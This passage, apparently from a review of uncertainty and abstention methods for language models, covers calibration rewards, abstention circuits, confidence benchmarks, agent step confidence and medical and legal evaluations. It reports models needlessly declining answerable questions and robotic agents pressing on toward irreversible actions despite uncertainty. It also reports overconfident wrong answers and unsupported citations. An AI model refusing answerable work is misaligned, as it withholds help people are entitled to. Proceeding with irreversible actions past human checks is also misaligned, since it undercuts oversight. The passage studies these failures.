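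The title overstates the role of efficiency, though. Rewarding the right response, regardless of length, also increased abstention and lowered accuracy by only 2 points. Much of the improvement probably came from training on unanswerable questions, which made up about 60% of the training set and for which abstention counted as the right response. SURE's clearer advantage is that it saves computation without the 9-point loss of accuracy that came with a simple length penalty.

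### The commit-abstain circuit

If a model can notice that a question has no answer and then answer it anyway, the problem may lie between the two steps. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, looked for it inside ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Before each model wrote anything, they compared its raw scores, or logits, for possible first tokens:

margin = highest logit of a token that begins an answer − highest logit of a token that begins an abstention

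A positive margin means the model leans towards answering. In one unanswerable example, the margin was 3.25, meaning the leading answer token was about 26 times as probable as the leading abstention token. The sign of the margin matched what the model then did in 97.6% of cases.

The margin separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an average AUROC of 0.81, so the models contained information about which questions were answerable. But the margin was positive for 27% of unanswerable questions. A model may therefore rank a question as less answerable than others and still lean towards answering it.

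To find the parts responsible, the researchers gave each component of a model a dial between 0 (off) and 1 (fully on). The search had three stages:

1. They adjusted all the dials together to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones.
2. They added pressure to turn every dial up. Components that stayed off despite this favoured abstaining.
3. They went back to the settings from the first stage and added pressure to turn every dial down. Components that stayed on favoured answering.

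Typically about 5% of a model's components counteracted the pressure, and Nguyen and colleagues call these the commit-abstain circuit. The components that promote answering tend to be in earlier layers than those that promote abstaining. The push towards abstaining came mostly from the last fifth of the layers and was often too weak to reverse the model's tendency to answer.

Removing the components that favour answering switched 31.7% of cases from abstaining to answering and only 3.4% the other way. This doesn't fit the picture of two opposing forces, in which removing these components should have made the models abstain more. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the components also help the model tell answerable questions from unanswerable ones.

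Strengthening the abstention components up to threefold reduced answers to unanswerable questions from 29.6% to 19.7% but raised needless abstentions from 32.0% to 41.5%, the same trade-off as moving a threshold. A small classifier that took the circuit's components as separate inputs made both errors less often. It made the right choice 81.4% of the time, 12.2 percentage points more than the margin alone, and reduced needless abstentions to 12.7%. On two new sets of questions, its gain over the margin shrank to 6.9 points.

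Like the probes described earlier, the classifier needs labelled questions and access to the model's internals. The study covers only unanswerable questions, so the circuit may not explain why a model gives the wrong dose when a right one exists.

### A reward for accurate confidence

Developers usually train reasoning models with the same all-or-nothing scoring that benchmarks use. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, change the reward so that the model also learns to state how likely its answer is to be right. They call the method reinforcement learning with calibration rewards, or RLCR. Each round of training works as follows:

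1. The model reasons about a question and writes an answer.
2. It writes an analysis of its own uncertainty and states a confidence q between 0 and 1.
3. A program compares the answer with the known one and sets c to 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
4. The program computes the reward for several attempts at the same question. Training makes attempts with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely.

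The reward is:

reward = c − (q − c)²

The squared term is the Brier score, a standard penalty for inaccurate probabilities. A right answer with 90% confidence scores 1 − 0.01 = 0.99. A wrong answer scores −0.81 at 90% confidence but only −0.01 at 10%.

If an answer has a 70% chance of being right, a model that states 70% confidence earns an average reward of 0.49, while one that states 100% earns 0.40. In general, the model earns the most by stating the true chance p, which gives an average reward of p². Because p² rises with p, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

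This second property depends on the kind of penalty. A logarithmic penalty also favours accurate confidence, but it can grow without limit. Under it, a model with a 10% chance of being right would lose about 0.23 on average for an honest attempt and nothing for a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence, so training could encourage wrong answers.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, removing one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two-thirds of them. They then tested it on HotpotQA and six other sets, and compared it with a model trained for right answers alone. They also tried adding a second model, trained to estimate whether the first one's answers were right:

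| | Before training | Reward for right answers only | The same, plus a second model for confidence | RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, HotpotQA | 39.7% | 63.0% | 63.0% | 62.1% |
| ECE, HotpotQA | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| AUROC, HotpotQA | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| Accuracy, other sets | 53.3% | 53.9% | 53.9% | 56.2% |
| ECE, other sets | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| AUROC, other sets | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.68 |

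When training rewarded only right answers, the model's stated confidence was no better than chance at picking out errors. RLCR, which also rewards calibrated confidence, improved this greatly with almost no loss of accuracy. The reward mattered more than having the model write an analysis of its uncertainty. Without that analysis, the RLCR model still had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.09 on HotpotQA, whereas asking the model trained only for right answers to analyse its uncertainty reduced its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34.

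RLCR improves calibration more than ranking. On HotpotQA, the ordinary model's average probability for the tokens in its answer had an AUROC of 0.72, slightly above RLCR's 0.69. On mathematics, for which the researchers trained separate models, RLCR had an AUROC of 0.67 and the second model had 0.78.

A system still has to apply a threshold to the model's stated confidence, because RLCR doesn't teach the model to abstain. Using a threshold without recalibration is risky on unfamiliar subjects, where the expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.21. The trained model also sometimes gave high confidence to two answers that couldn't both be true.

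### Training the model or adding a selector

A developer can also train the model to choose between answering and abstaining, or leave the model unchanged and train a selector, a separate component that decides whether to show each answer. Terven and colleagues compared the two approaches in October 2026 with Qwen3-14B. Every question came with a threshold τ. A right answer scored 1 − τ, a wrong one scored −τ and abstaining scored 0. These are the scores from Kalai and colleagues' rule multiplied by 1 − τ.

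For the first approach, they used reinforcement learning on 504 TriviaQA questions in four variants, with three runs of each. For the second, the untrained model wrote four answers to each of 2,000 questions. They then trained a copy of the model with a small set of extra weights to predict from the question and answer whether the answer was right. As a simpler comparison, they took P(True) from the untrained model and calibrated it on 500 other questions.

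They tested everything at thresholds of 65% and 85%, which hadn't appeared in the reinforcement learning. The table gives averages over both thresholds, with the best of the four trained variants:

| Method | TriviaQA: answered | TriviaQA: wrong among answers | TriviaQA: score | NQ-Open: answered | NQ-Open: wrong among answers | NQ-Open: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold stated in the prompt, no training | 79.4% | 42.9% | −0.141 | 57.1% | 74.1% | −0.279 |
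| Model trained to abstain | 27.6% | 22.1% | 0.009 | 10.0% | 48.5% | −0.023 |
| Calibrated P(True) | 20.2% | 23.0% | 0.024 | 10.7% | 63.6% | −0.031 |
| Separate selector | 30.9% | 14.5% | 0.042 | 9.5% | 43.0% | −0.012 |
| Always abstaining | 0% | – | 0 | 0% | – | 0 |

On TriviaQA, the selector answered one and a half times as many questions as calibrated P(True), and a smaller share of its answers were wrong. It did better in all three runs. It also took less time to train, at 1.9 hours for three runs compared with 23.7 hours for the twelve reinforcement learning runs.

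All the reinforcement learning variants reduced wrong answers compared with the untrained model, but the choice of variant made no consistent difference. One reason is that the training uses only the differences between the scores of the model's attempts. At a threshold of 60%, a right answer scores 0.4 and a wrong one −0.6. At 90%, they score 0.1 and −0.9. The difference is 1 in both cases, so a model that answers every time gets no information about the threshold. It has to abstain in some attempts before it can learn that abstaining improves its score.

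The comparison doesn't show that selectors are always better, because the selector learned from more questions and Terven and colleagues tested only one model, with limited training. In the mathematics test described earlier, reinforcement learning did improve a model's choice between solving a problem and passing it on.

The selector carried over poorly to NQ-Open, a different set of questions taken from Google searches. Its AUROC there was 0.79, well above the 0.65 of P(True), but its probabilities were too high. At the 85% threshold, no more than about 15% of the answers should have been wrong, but 33.8% were, so always abstaining would have scored better.

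Strict grading explains part of this. In a check of 150 responses, 40 were right answers that the grading program had marked wrong because the wording differed. With those corrections, the selector's score on NQ-Open rose to −0.004, which is still not clearly better than giving no answers.

### When abstention follows the prompt

A model that has learned to abstain may be responding more to the form of the question than to its own chance of being right. In July 2025, Ling and colleagues reported that an extra answer option can make models decline questions they can answer. Instructions can also change how often a model abstains. On the SimpleQA test, Claude Opus 4.5 answered 37% of questions correctly when the prompt didn't mention scoring and 46% when the prompt told it to make its best guess. Without that instruction, it had abstained on about a third of the questions, so it could have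 answered many of those correctly.

Terven and colleagues' results suggest a similar habit. When the threshold rose from 65% to 85%, their trained model should have stopped giving answers that had between a 65% and 85% chance of being right. Yet the share of questions it answered fell by only 2.0 percentage points. The share fell by 2.2 points for a control model whose training reward had never depended on the stated threshold. For the separate selector, which applies the threshold to a calculated probability, it fell from about 41% to 21%.

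A developer can test for this by asking the same questions with and without the option to abstain. If the model declines many questions that it answers correctly when it can't abstain, its abstentions are a poor guide to which questions it can answer. The test should also include questions unlike the training examples. Tsvilodub and colleagues, for instance, trained and tested their models with a prompt that included a warning about missing information, so the models might abstain less when a user gives no such warning.

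### Where leading models stand

*AA-Omniscience* (2025) is a benchmark of factual recall that penalises wrong guesses. Its net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so a wrong answer lowers the score and abstaining leaves it unchanged. When Artificial Analysis (2025), the company behind it, launched the benchmark in November 2025, even the best models scored only slightly above 0.

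Artificial Analysis released a revised version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, in October 2026 without the questions that had become too easy. Claude Fable 5.2 leads its December 2026 standings with 79% right answers and a net score of 67. It therefore gives about 12 wrong answers per 100 questions and leaves about 9 without a full answer.

Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest "hallucination rate", at 4%. This doesn't mean that 4% of its answers are wrong. The rate covers only questions that the model didn't get right:

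hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + abstentions)

For Fable, this rate is about 12/21, or 57%. When Fable doesn't answer correctly, it gives a wrong answer more often than it abstains, while Carbon nearly always abstains. But the rate doesn't measure how much a model knows. A model that never answered would score 0%, and LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest rate at 8%.

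The published summary names the three leaders on each measure, and Carbon appears only for its hallucination rate. Its net score can't be above 64, the third-highest, which means that it gets at most about 66% of questions right. The table shows how it would compare with Fable at several possible levels of accuracy. These are calculations from rounded figures, and the last column gives the score if a wrong answer cost 9 instead of 1:

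| Model | Right answers | Wrong answers | Score if an error costs 1 | Score if an error costs 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 12% | 67 | −29 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, if 10% right | 10% | 3.6% | 6 | −22 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, if 30% right | 30% | 2.8% | 27 | 5 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, if 50% right | 50% | 2.0% | 48 | 32 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, if 65% right | 65% | 1.4% | 64 | 52 |

Fable scores higher than Carbon at any of these levels when the penalty for an error is 1. When the penalty is 9, Carbon scores higher as long as it gets more than about 15% of questions right, even if the rounding favours Fable as much as possible. At that penalty, Fable also scores lower than a model that always abstains.

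The calculation assumes that neither model would change its answers under the higher penalty. Fable might abstain more if its instructions stated the 9-point penalty for errors, or if a selector filtered its answers. A hospital that wants Fable's wider knowledge would have to test whether either change removes enough wrong answers.

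## Uncertainty over many turns and searches

Many systems, called agents, now work through a task in steps. The model searches, reads or runs a tool such as a calculator, then decides what to do next. To dose cefepime, an agent might read the patient's creatinine level from her record, calculate her creatinine clearance, find the drug's label and recommend a dose. If it picks up last week's creatinine result in the first step, it can do everything else correctly and still recommend too much. Sampling the last step ten times wouldn't reveal the mistake, because every sample would start from the same wrong number.

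Tools and outside sources add their own uncertainty. A record may be out of date, or two searches may return different doses. In their study of agents, Lin and colleagues point out that examining the model can't measure this kind of uncertainty. An agent can sometimes reduce it by repeating a failed query or checking a second source. Timing also matters because a low score on the final answer comes too late if the agent has already sent the order to the pharmacy.

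### Unsupported claims in long conversations

*HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tests models in conversations where each reply builds on the last. Its 950 opening questions cover legal cases, medical guidelines and research papers (250 each) and coding (200). A second model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions. Except on coding questions, the instructions require a citation for every factual claim.

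An automated judge then looked up a sample of the claims and read the cited sources, including PDFs. It counted a claim as a hallucination if the reference didn't exist, had wrong details or didn't fully support the claim, so a true claim with the wrong citation also counted. On about 120 test claims, the judge agreed with human annotators 97.0% of the time about the reference and 87.9% of the time about whether it supported the claim. For coding, the judge marked a whole response as wrong if it contained an invented package, function or installation command.

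| Model | Law | Medicine | Research | Coding | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8% | 85.6% | 84.0% | 25.7% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with web search | 33.0% | 29.2% | 29.6% | 29.0% | 30.2% |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 33.5% | 74.0% | 75.3% | 32.2% | 53.8% |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning and web search | 35.6% | 48.8% | 52.6% | 15.8% | 38.2% |

The averages combine single claims with whole coding responses. In the three subjects with citations, web search cut Claude's rate of unsupported claims from about 71% to 31%. The rate rose in two cases, Claude on coding and GPT-5.2 on law, but both increases are small enough to be due to chance. The models date from late 2025, so current ones may well do better.

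Search fixed invented references much more reliably than it fixed unsupported claims. On the research questions, the errors divide as follows:

| Model | Reference missing or wrong | Real reference that doesn't support the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 45.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with web search | 7.0% | 22.6% |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 28.1% | 47.2% |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning and web search | 6.4% | 46.2% |

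Nearly all of GPT-5.2's improvement came from better references. Almost half of its claims still cited a real source that didn't support them, so a program that only checks whether a citation exists would miss most of its remaining errors. Fan and colleagues note that the models couldn't open PDFs from the links they found. GPT-5.2 cited more research papers, while Claude cited more encyclopedic pages. This probably explains much of the difference between them.

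In law, medicine and research, hallucination rates rose over the three turns, which Fan and colleagues attribute to models building on their own earlier mistakes. On the research questions, GPT-5.2 without reasoning repeated 34 of its 166 incorrect first-turn references in later turns, and Claude Opus 4.5 repeated 10 of its 256. In coding, hallucination rates fell because the follow-up questions narrowed the task to fixing one function or handling one special case.

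Repeated references can explain only part of the rise, since most false references didn't reappear. The follow-up questions may also have asked for more obscure details. Correcting the false references in a conversation and then asking the same later questions would separate the two explanations. Either way, it makes sense to correct a false reference as soon as a check finds it, because the model reads the whole conversation before each reply.

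In a separate test of 350 short questions, the models abstained more often when asked about invented artworks and papers than about real but obscure ones. Fan and colleagues suggest that an obscure item leaves some trace in the training text, which encourages a guess. A model that refuses to discuss a fictitious court case may therefore still invent details about a real one that few people have written about.

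### Why confidence in each step doesn't give confidence in the whole

Suppose a task takes ten steps and each has a 95% chance of success. If the steps are independent, the chance that all ten succeed is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. If they always succeed or fail together, it is 95%. If no run contains more than one error, it is 50%. A confidence score of 95% for each step is calibrated in all three cases.

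Lin and colleagues prove the same point with two steps that depend on one coin toss. Each step succeeds half the time, so multiplying the confidence scores gives 25%. But if both steps need heads, the task succeeds half the time, and if one needs heads and the other tails, it never succeeds. For any two steps with success rates p₁ and p₂, the chance that both succeed is:

p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

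Here ρ is the correlation between the two outcomes. It is 1 when both steps need heads, −1 when they need opposite sides and 0 when the outcomes are independent.

Multiplying the numbers for each step gives the chance that the whole run succeeds if each number is the chance that a step succeeds given that all the earlier ones did. These conditional chances are hard to estimate for late steps, because few runs get that far without an error.

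Two effects push the simple product in opposite directions. Overconfidence makes it too high. If a model states 95% confidence in steps that succeed 90% of the time, it would predict a 60% chance that ten independent steps all succeed, but the true chance is 35%. Lin and colleagues saw this in chains of four unrelated questions, where expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.16–0.20 for single answers to 0.36–0.53 for whole chains.

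When the steps' successes are positively correlated, multiplying their success rates underestimates the chance that all of them succeed. Lin and colleagues measured this in ALFWorld, a simulated household where an agent finds and moves objects. They counted a step as correct if it didn't lengthen the shortest route to the goal, as computed by a planning program. For a small Qwen model, multiplying the steps' actual success rates gave a 49.0% chance of 20 correct steps in a row, while the observed rate was 62.2%. Over 50 steps, the figures were 13.9% and 27.4%.

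The product also treats every failed step as final, whereas an agent can often search again. Tran-Truong and Le (2026) instead model a task as moves between states, some of which end the task. Suppose each search has a 60% chance of leading to the right answer, a 10% chance of leading to a wrong one and a 30% chance of finding nothing, after which the agent tries again. The chance that it eventually answers correctly is 0.60 / (1 − 0.30), or 86%. This figure is too high if one failed search makes the next more likely to fail.

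### Checking confidence during a task

Another approach is to ask the model at every step (a "checkpoint" in Lin and colleagues' terms) how likely the whole task is to succeed, then compare its estimates with the final outcomes. Asking adds only a line of text per step, whereas drawing ten samples at each of 50 steps would take 500 generations. Repeating whole runs may be impossible if the agent sends messages or deletes files.

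They tested four models. Two answered 300 HotpotQA questions in at most six steps, and two smaller ones worked in ALFWorld for up to 50. As a baseline, a simple formula predicted success from the step number alone. The last two columns give average stated confidence minus the actual success rate, in percentage points, so a positive number means overconfidence:

| Model and task | Tasks completed | AUROC, stated confidence | AUROC, step number | Gap at early steps | Gap at late steps |
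|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, HotpotQA | 65.7% | 0.591 | 0.562 | −10 | +29 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, HotpotQA | 71.7% | Above the step number | 0.495 | +25 | +61 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, ALFWorld | 51.4% | 0.533 | 0.755 | −12 | +42 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ALFWorld | 31.7% | 0.293 | 0.768 | +30 | +83 |

In ALFWorld, the step number predicted whether a run would succeed far better than the models' stated confidence did. Successful runs end early, so most runs still going at step 40 fail. The easiest type of task took 16 steps on average and succeeded 97% of the time, while the hardest took 46 and succeeded 14% of the time. Llama's stated confidence had an AUROC well below 0.5, so it tended to be higher in runs that failed.

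On HotpotQA, most runs took about three steps, so the step number contained little information. Gemini's confidence ranked its runs better than the step number did, although its ECE was 0.248. For Qwen2.5-32B, the difference was too small to establish which ranked runs better. A team therefore has to compare stated confidence with the step number on its own tasks before relying on either.

All four models were more overconfident late in a task than early in it, although the late figure for Gemini comes from only 13 checkpoints. An average over all steps can hide this. Qwen2.5-32B's confidence was 17 points too low at the first step and 32 points too high at the sixth, but its overall ECE was only 0.125. Recalibrating all the checkpoints together reduced the ECE to 0.028 but left the late overconfidence almost unchanged. Teams should therefore check calibration separately at different stages,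 even though fewer runs reach the later ones.

Recalibration also lowered Llama's calibration error without making its confidence useful. It replaced nearly every value with about 11%, the average success rate across checkpoints. The ECE fell below 0.001, but the AUROC was about 0.5, so the score was no better at identifying failing runs than the constant 90% described at the start.

The ALFWorld runs also show that a warning has to come early. In runs with an error, the first error came about a third of the way through for Qwen and a fifth for Llama. At that step, the models' average confidence in the action was about 85%. In roughly six out of ten of these runs, the agent later got back to where it had been before the error, but only 10% of Qwen's and 8% of Llama's went on to succeed.

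Lin and colleagues blame the steps spent undoing the damage, which left too few to finish the task within the limit. The published totals imply that runs without an error succeeded about 78% of the time for Qwen and 71% for Llama. Harder tasks may explain part of the difference between runs with and without errors, since they make both errors and failure more likely.

### Whether intervening would change the outcome

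A high risk of failure doesn't necessarily mean that an intervention will help. Lin and colleagues therefore recommend a test that Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2026, which compares the expected result of intervening now with that of carrying on:

benefit of intervening = expected value if the system intervenes − expected value if it continues

As before, a correct dose is worth 1, a wrong dose −9 and a question to the doctor −0.3. Suppose the agent has a 40% chance of recommending a wrong dose because it lacks information on which infection the patient has. Carrying on without asking has an expected value of 0.6 − 0.4 × 9 = −3.0. If asking the doctor cuts the risk to 5%, asking has an expected value of 0.95 − 0.05 × 9 − 0.3 = 0.2, which is 3.2 higher.

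If a nurse has already given the dose, the risk that it was wrong is still 40%, but asking about the infection can no longer prevent an error, so its benefit for that purpose is now −0.3. Alerting the doctor could still limit any harm, so the system has to assess each possible intervention separately.

The benefit of intervening is hard to estimate because a team can't observe the same run both with and without the intervention. The team could choose at random whether to intervene in simulated cases and compare the outcomes. Lin and colleagues also advise turning off automatic stopping when testing a confidence score, or correcting for its effect, because the score otherwise determines which runs continue and the team never sees how the stopped ones would have ended.

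### Rules for stopping, searching again, asking and handing over

**Stopping.** The simplest rule is to stop when the estimated chance of success falls below a threshold. Stated confidence is often too high late in a task, so a limit on the number of steps is a useful backup. In the HotpotQA test with Qwen2.5-32B, 77% of three-step runs were right, compared with 13% of the 15 runs that reached the six-step limit. But a step limit can't detect a quick, wrong answer, and it may cut off a difficult task the agent could have finished.

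**Searching again.** An agent can keep collecting evidence until it has enough to accept or reject an answer. Morandi (2026) uses the sequential probability ratio test, a classic statistical procedure, to decide when several models should stop debating. The same test could decide when an agent should stop consulting sources. Suppose a source supports a correct dose 80% of the time and an incorrect one 20% of the time. Each supporting source adds ln(0.80/0.20) = 1.39 to a running total, and each contradicting source subtracts 1.39. With a 5% tolerance for each kind of error, the system accepts the dose above 2.94 and rejects it below −2.94.

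Three supporting sources would be enough, but only if they are independent. *HALLUHARD*'s results also suggest that finding more papers helps little if the model can't read them.

Checking repeatedly creates the same problem as testing many thresholds, because each check is another chance to approve a wrong step by luck. Some statistical tests stay valid no matter how often someone looks at the results, but Lin and colleagues say adapting these tests to agents remains an open problem.

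Asking the user makes sense when they have the missing information. Deng and colleagues (2026) choose the question whose answer should most reduce the entropy over what the user might mean, and ask it only if the reduction is worth the user's time. If four doses are equally likely, the entropy is 1.39 nats. Asking about the infection reduces it to 0.69 nats if the answer leaves two equally likely doses. Asking about the patient's age doesn't reduce it if all four doses remain equally likely. The experiments by Dong and colleagues described earlier support this kind of rule.

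**Handing over.** An agent should pass a case to a person if:

agent's expected loss > person's expected loss + cost of asking

If a wrong dose means a loss of 9, an agent that is wrong 20% of the time has an expected loss of 1.80, and a pharmacist who is wrong 5% of the time has an expected loss of 0.45. Handing the case over is better even if doing so adds a loss of 0.3. But in a rare case where the pharmacist would be wrong 18% of the time, the pharmacist's expected loss is 1.62, and handing over raises it to 1.92, which is more than the agent's 1.80. The cases in which the agent is least certain are therefore not always the best ones to hand over.

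The agent also has to hand over before it does something irreversible, and agents don't reliably stop in time. Lin and colleagues cite a 2026 benchmark by Yeke and colleagues in which robotic agents carried on despite uncertainty about what they saw and what they could physically do. A safer design restricts irreversible actions from the start, however confident the agent is. A hospital could let an agent search and calculate freely but require a pharmacist to approve every order. This would take some of the pharmacist's time even when the dose is right, but it doesn't depend on the agent noticing its own mistake.

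## Evidence from medicine and law

A hospital could stop requiring a pharmacist to approve every order if confidence scores, retrieval or abstention prevented enough harmful errors without withholding too many useful answers. Most studies test these methods on exam questions or stored records rather than in live care, and many of the models tested are now old. But several studies include enough detail to calculate how many errors the methods prevented and how many useful answers they withheld.

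### Confidence scores on medical exam questions

Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2025), in *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*, gave nine models 2,522 multiple-choice questions from the US medical licensing exam. Each model picked a letter and stated its confidence from 0 to 100. The researchers also recorded the probability that the model had assigned to the letter. For each signal and model, they then found the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. These are the results for five of the models:

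| Model | AUROC, stated confidence | AUROC, token probability | Right answers above the token threshold | Wrong answers above it | Accuracy above it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.70 | 0.87 | 79% | 13% | 98% |
| GPT-4 | 0.61 | 0.82 | 71% | 17% | 94% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.58 | 0.84 | 66% | 10% | 96% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.52 | 0.70 | 66% | 37% | 73% |
| Phi-3-Mini | 0.51 | 0.71 | 44% | 12% | 82% |

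Token probability separated right answers from wrong ones better than stated confidence did for all nine models. GPT-3.5's stated confidence was nearly useless for this, since even the best threshold accepted 95% of its right answers and 91% of its wrong ones.

GPT-4o answered 89% of the questions correctly. Out of 1,000 questions, a filter on its token probability would show about 717 answers, 14 of them wrong. It would withhold 96 wrong answers and 187 right ones, or about two right answers for every wrong one. A filter on stated confidence would do worse, showing 29 wrong answers and withholding about 303 right ones.

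These figures slightly overstate performance, because the researchers chose the thresholds on the same questions they used to measure it. The best threshold for GPT-4o rounds to 100%, so a hospital that chose 95% because it sounded cautious could let more errors through. The format also suits token probabilities unusually well, because each answer is a single letter.

The signal was weaker in some other languages. On exam questions from mainland China, its AUROC fell to 0.56 for Phi-3-Mini and 0.59 for the smallest Llama model. The main tests date from mid-2024 and leave out Claude and Gemini, whose interfaces didn't provide token probabilities.

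### The chance that a patient has a disease

A high token probability can show that an exam answer is likely to be right, but it doesn't measure a patient's chance of being ill. Gao, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models*, tested this with the records of 660 hospital patients. They turned each patient's vital signs and laboratory results into text and asked Mistral 7B and Llama 3 70B whether the patient had sepsis, an irregular heartbeat or heart failure. Doctors had already determined the diagnoses from the patients' charts.

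Neither signal did better than chance, with an average AUROC of 0.50 for the token probability of "yes" and 0.51 for the model's stated percentage. A conventional classifier trained on the patients' original numbers beat both on all three diagnoses. A classifier trained on the language models' hidden states came close to the conventional one for sepsis. But the hidden states also contain the patient data, so the classifier could have learned the connection between that data and sepsis itself, even if the models hadn't recognised sepsis.

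The token probabilities always fell between 0.323 and 0.337, so they barely distinguished one patient from another. Stated confidence was erratic. Adding the patient's sex to the text lowered Llama's calibration error for heart failure from 0.77 to 0.01. The model had probably switched to stating low confidence for nearly everyone, which would fit because only 11% of the patients had the condition.

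Both models are old and a newer one might do better, but the two studies measure different things. On an exam, the probability reflects how well an option fits what the model has learned from medical writing. A patient's risk depends on how often similar patients have the disease, and a next-token probability doesn't measure that. A hospital shouldn't display this probability as a diagnostic risk unless the hospital has tested it on its own patients.

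### Permission to say "I don't know"

A simpler safeguard is to let the model answer "I do not know". In *Performance of Large Language Models in Numerical Versus Semantic Medical Knowledge*, Avnat, Levy and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus about 24,500 multiple-choice questions that included that option. Most were numeric, such as which range contains the percentage of patients with a given disorder who have a certain symptom.

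Claude answered 63.7% of the 22,000 numeric questions and got 61.3% of those right. GPT-4 answered 96.4% and got 56.7% right. Six doctors and medical students scored 82.3% on a sample of 100 questions when they could also decline.

Avnat and colleagues compared models' answer rates with their accuracy across kinds of disorder. The correlation was 0.12 for Claude and 0.43 for GPT-4, and neither was statistically significant. They conclude that how often a model answers doesn't reliably predict its accuracy. But the reported significance levels imply that they compared only about 14 kinds of disorder, too few to rule out a moderate relationship. The test also can't show whether a model declined the right questions within each kind.

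The published totals allow a more direct check. GPT-4 got 59.5% of the 13,867 numeric questions that both models answered right, compared with 51.5% of the 7,348 that it answered and Claude declined. Claude's abstentions therefore fell on somewhat harder questions, but they were a weak signal of difficulty. GPT-4, a model of the same generation, correctly answered about 47% of all 7,995 numeric questions that Claude declined.

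Claude gave 3,755 fewer wrong answers than GPT-4 and 3,455 fewer right ones. By the formula introduced earlier, Claude does better if the harm of a wrong answer is more than about 0.92 times the benefit of a right one. If the harm is more than about 1.6 times the benefit, a system that never answered would do better than both.

Other models hardly use the option. In *Retrieval-Augmented Language Models for Clinical Decision Support*, Arzehgar, Varasteh Yazdi and colleagues (2026) asked four models to sort 169 patients with rare inherited immune disorders into ten classes. Two of the four prompts allowed the answer "I don't know". Over repeated runs with short and full records, the models had roughly 8,100 chances to give that answer. Only DeepSeek-R1 gave it, three times, all for the same patient.

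Declining was reasonable, because even the best of the four models, Gemini 1.5 Pro, had an F1 score of 43% without retrieved documents. F1 combines the share of patients in each class that the model identified with the share of its labels that were correct. All four models are now old, and the scoring counted "I don't know" as an error.

### Retrieving a clinical guideline

Retrieval helped much more than permission to abstain. When Arzehgar and colleagues gave Gemini passages from a textbook and an official classification of the disorders, its best F1 rose to 67%. Even then, it still put many patients in the wrong class.

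Vollmer, Schorn and colleagues (2026), in *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models*, tested retrieval on a narrower task. They wrote 50 questions about the German guideline on cancer of the mouth and put them to five models, with and without five passages from the guideline. A separate model, Claude Sonnet 5, compared each answer with the guideline's own answer, without being told which version it was reading. It rated accuracy from 1 to 5 and marked answers that contained false or made-up content:

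| Model | Answers with false content, no retrieval | Answers with false content, retrieval | Gain in accuracy rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 64% | 4% | 0.86 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 58% | 6% | 0.72 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 36% | 4% | 0.94 |
| GPT-5 | 28% | 4% | 0.30, not significant |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 26% | 2% | 0.36, not significant |
| All five | 42% | 4% | 0.64 |

The two strongest models gained little in overall accuracy, partly because their ratings were already near the top of the scale. But the share of their answers with false content, which matters more for safety, fell steeply. On 25 further questions, the share of such answers across all models fell from 32% to 1%.

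Retrieval also made answers easier to check. Resolvable citations, which point to a passage the system retrieved, rose from 0% to between 51% and 89%, depending on the model. The 0% was inevitable because a model without the passages can't cite a location in them, so the 89% is more useful to a doctor than the size of the rise. At 51%, many answers remained hard to trace.

The human ratings are weak evidence. The researchers removed citations so that three specialists could rate the answers without knowing which came from retrieval, but when asked to guess, the specialists were right 98.5% of the time. Ratings for one retrieval system rose from 3.80 in an earlier round to 4.78 in this one, which Vollmer and colleagues attribute to raised expectations. The automated judge agreed closely with the specialists, but both may have preferred answers that looked well supported.

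The starting level of false content is also uncertain. In the earlier round, the specialists found false content in only 1.3% of Mistral's answers without retrieval, while the judge found it in 36%. The reduction with retrieval is better supported, because the same judge applied the same definition to answers with and without it. Retrieval also shortened the average answer from 484 to 264 words, which gave fewer opportunities for errors, but a large reduction remained after the researchers adjusted for length.

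GPT-5's rate of 4% means only two answers out of 50, so by the Clopper–Pearson method the true rate could be as high as 12%. Every question had an answer in the guideline, so the test can't show whether the models would abstain when the guideline doesn't cover a patient's problem.

### Missed emergencies and false alarms

Patients' own messages are much harder to handle than questions written from a guideline. Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *AI safety evaluation in an underrepresented population*, collected 2,000 text messages that Medicaid patients in three US states had sent to their care teams. Medicaid is public health insurance mainly for people with low incomes. Doctors found a hazard, such as a child's overdose or a problem in pregnancy, in 165 of the messages.

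The tools had to flag those messages. Sensitivity is the share of hazardous messages that a tool flags, and specificity is the share of harmless messages that it does not flag. The researchers set a benchmark of at least 0.80 on both for a tool to work without a clinician. None of the 13 tools met it, nor did any of the hundreds of combinations the researchers tried.

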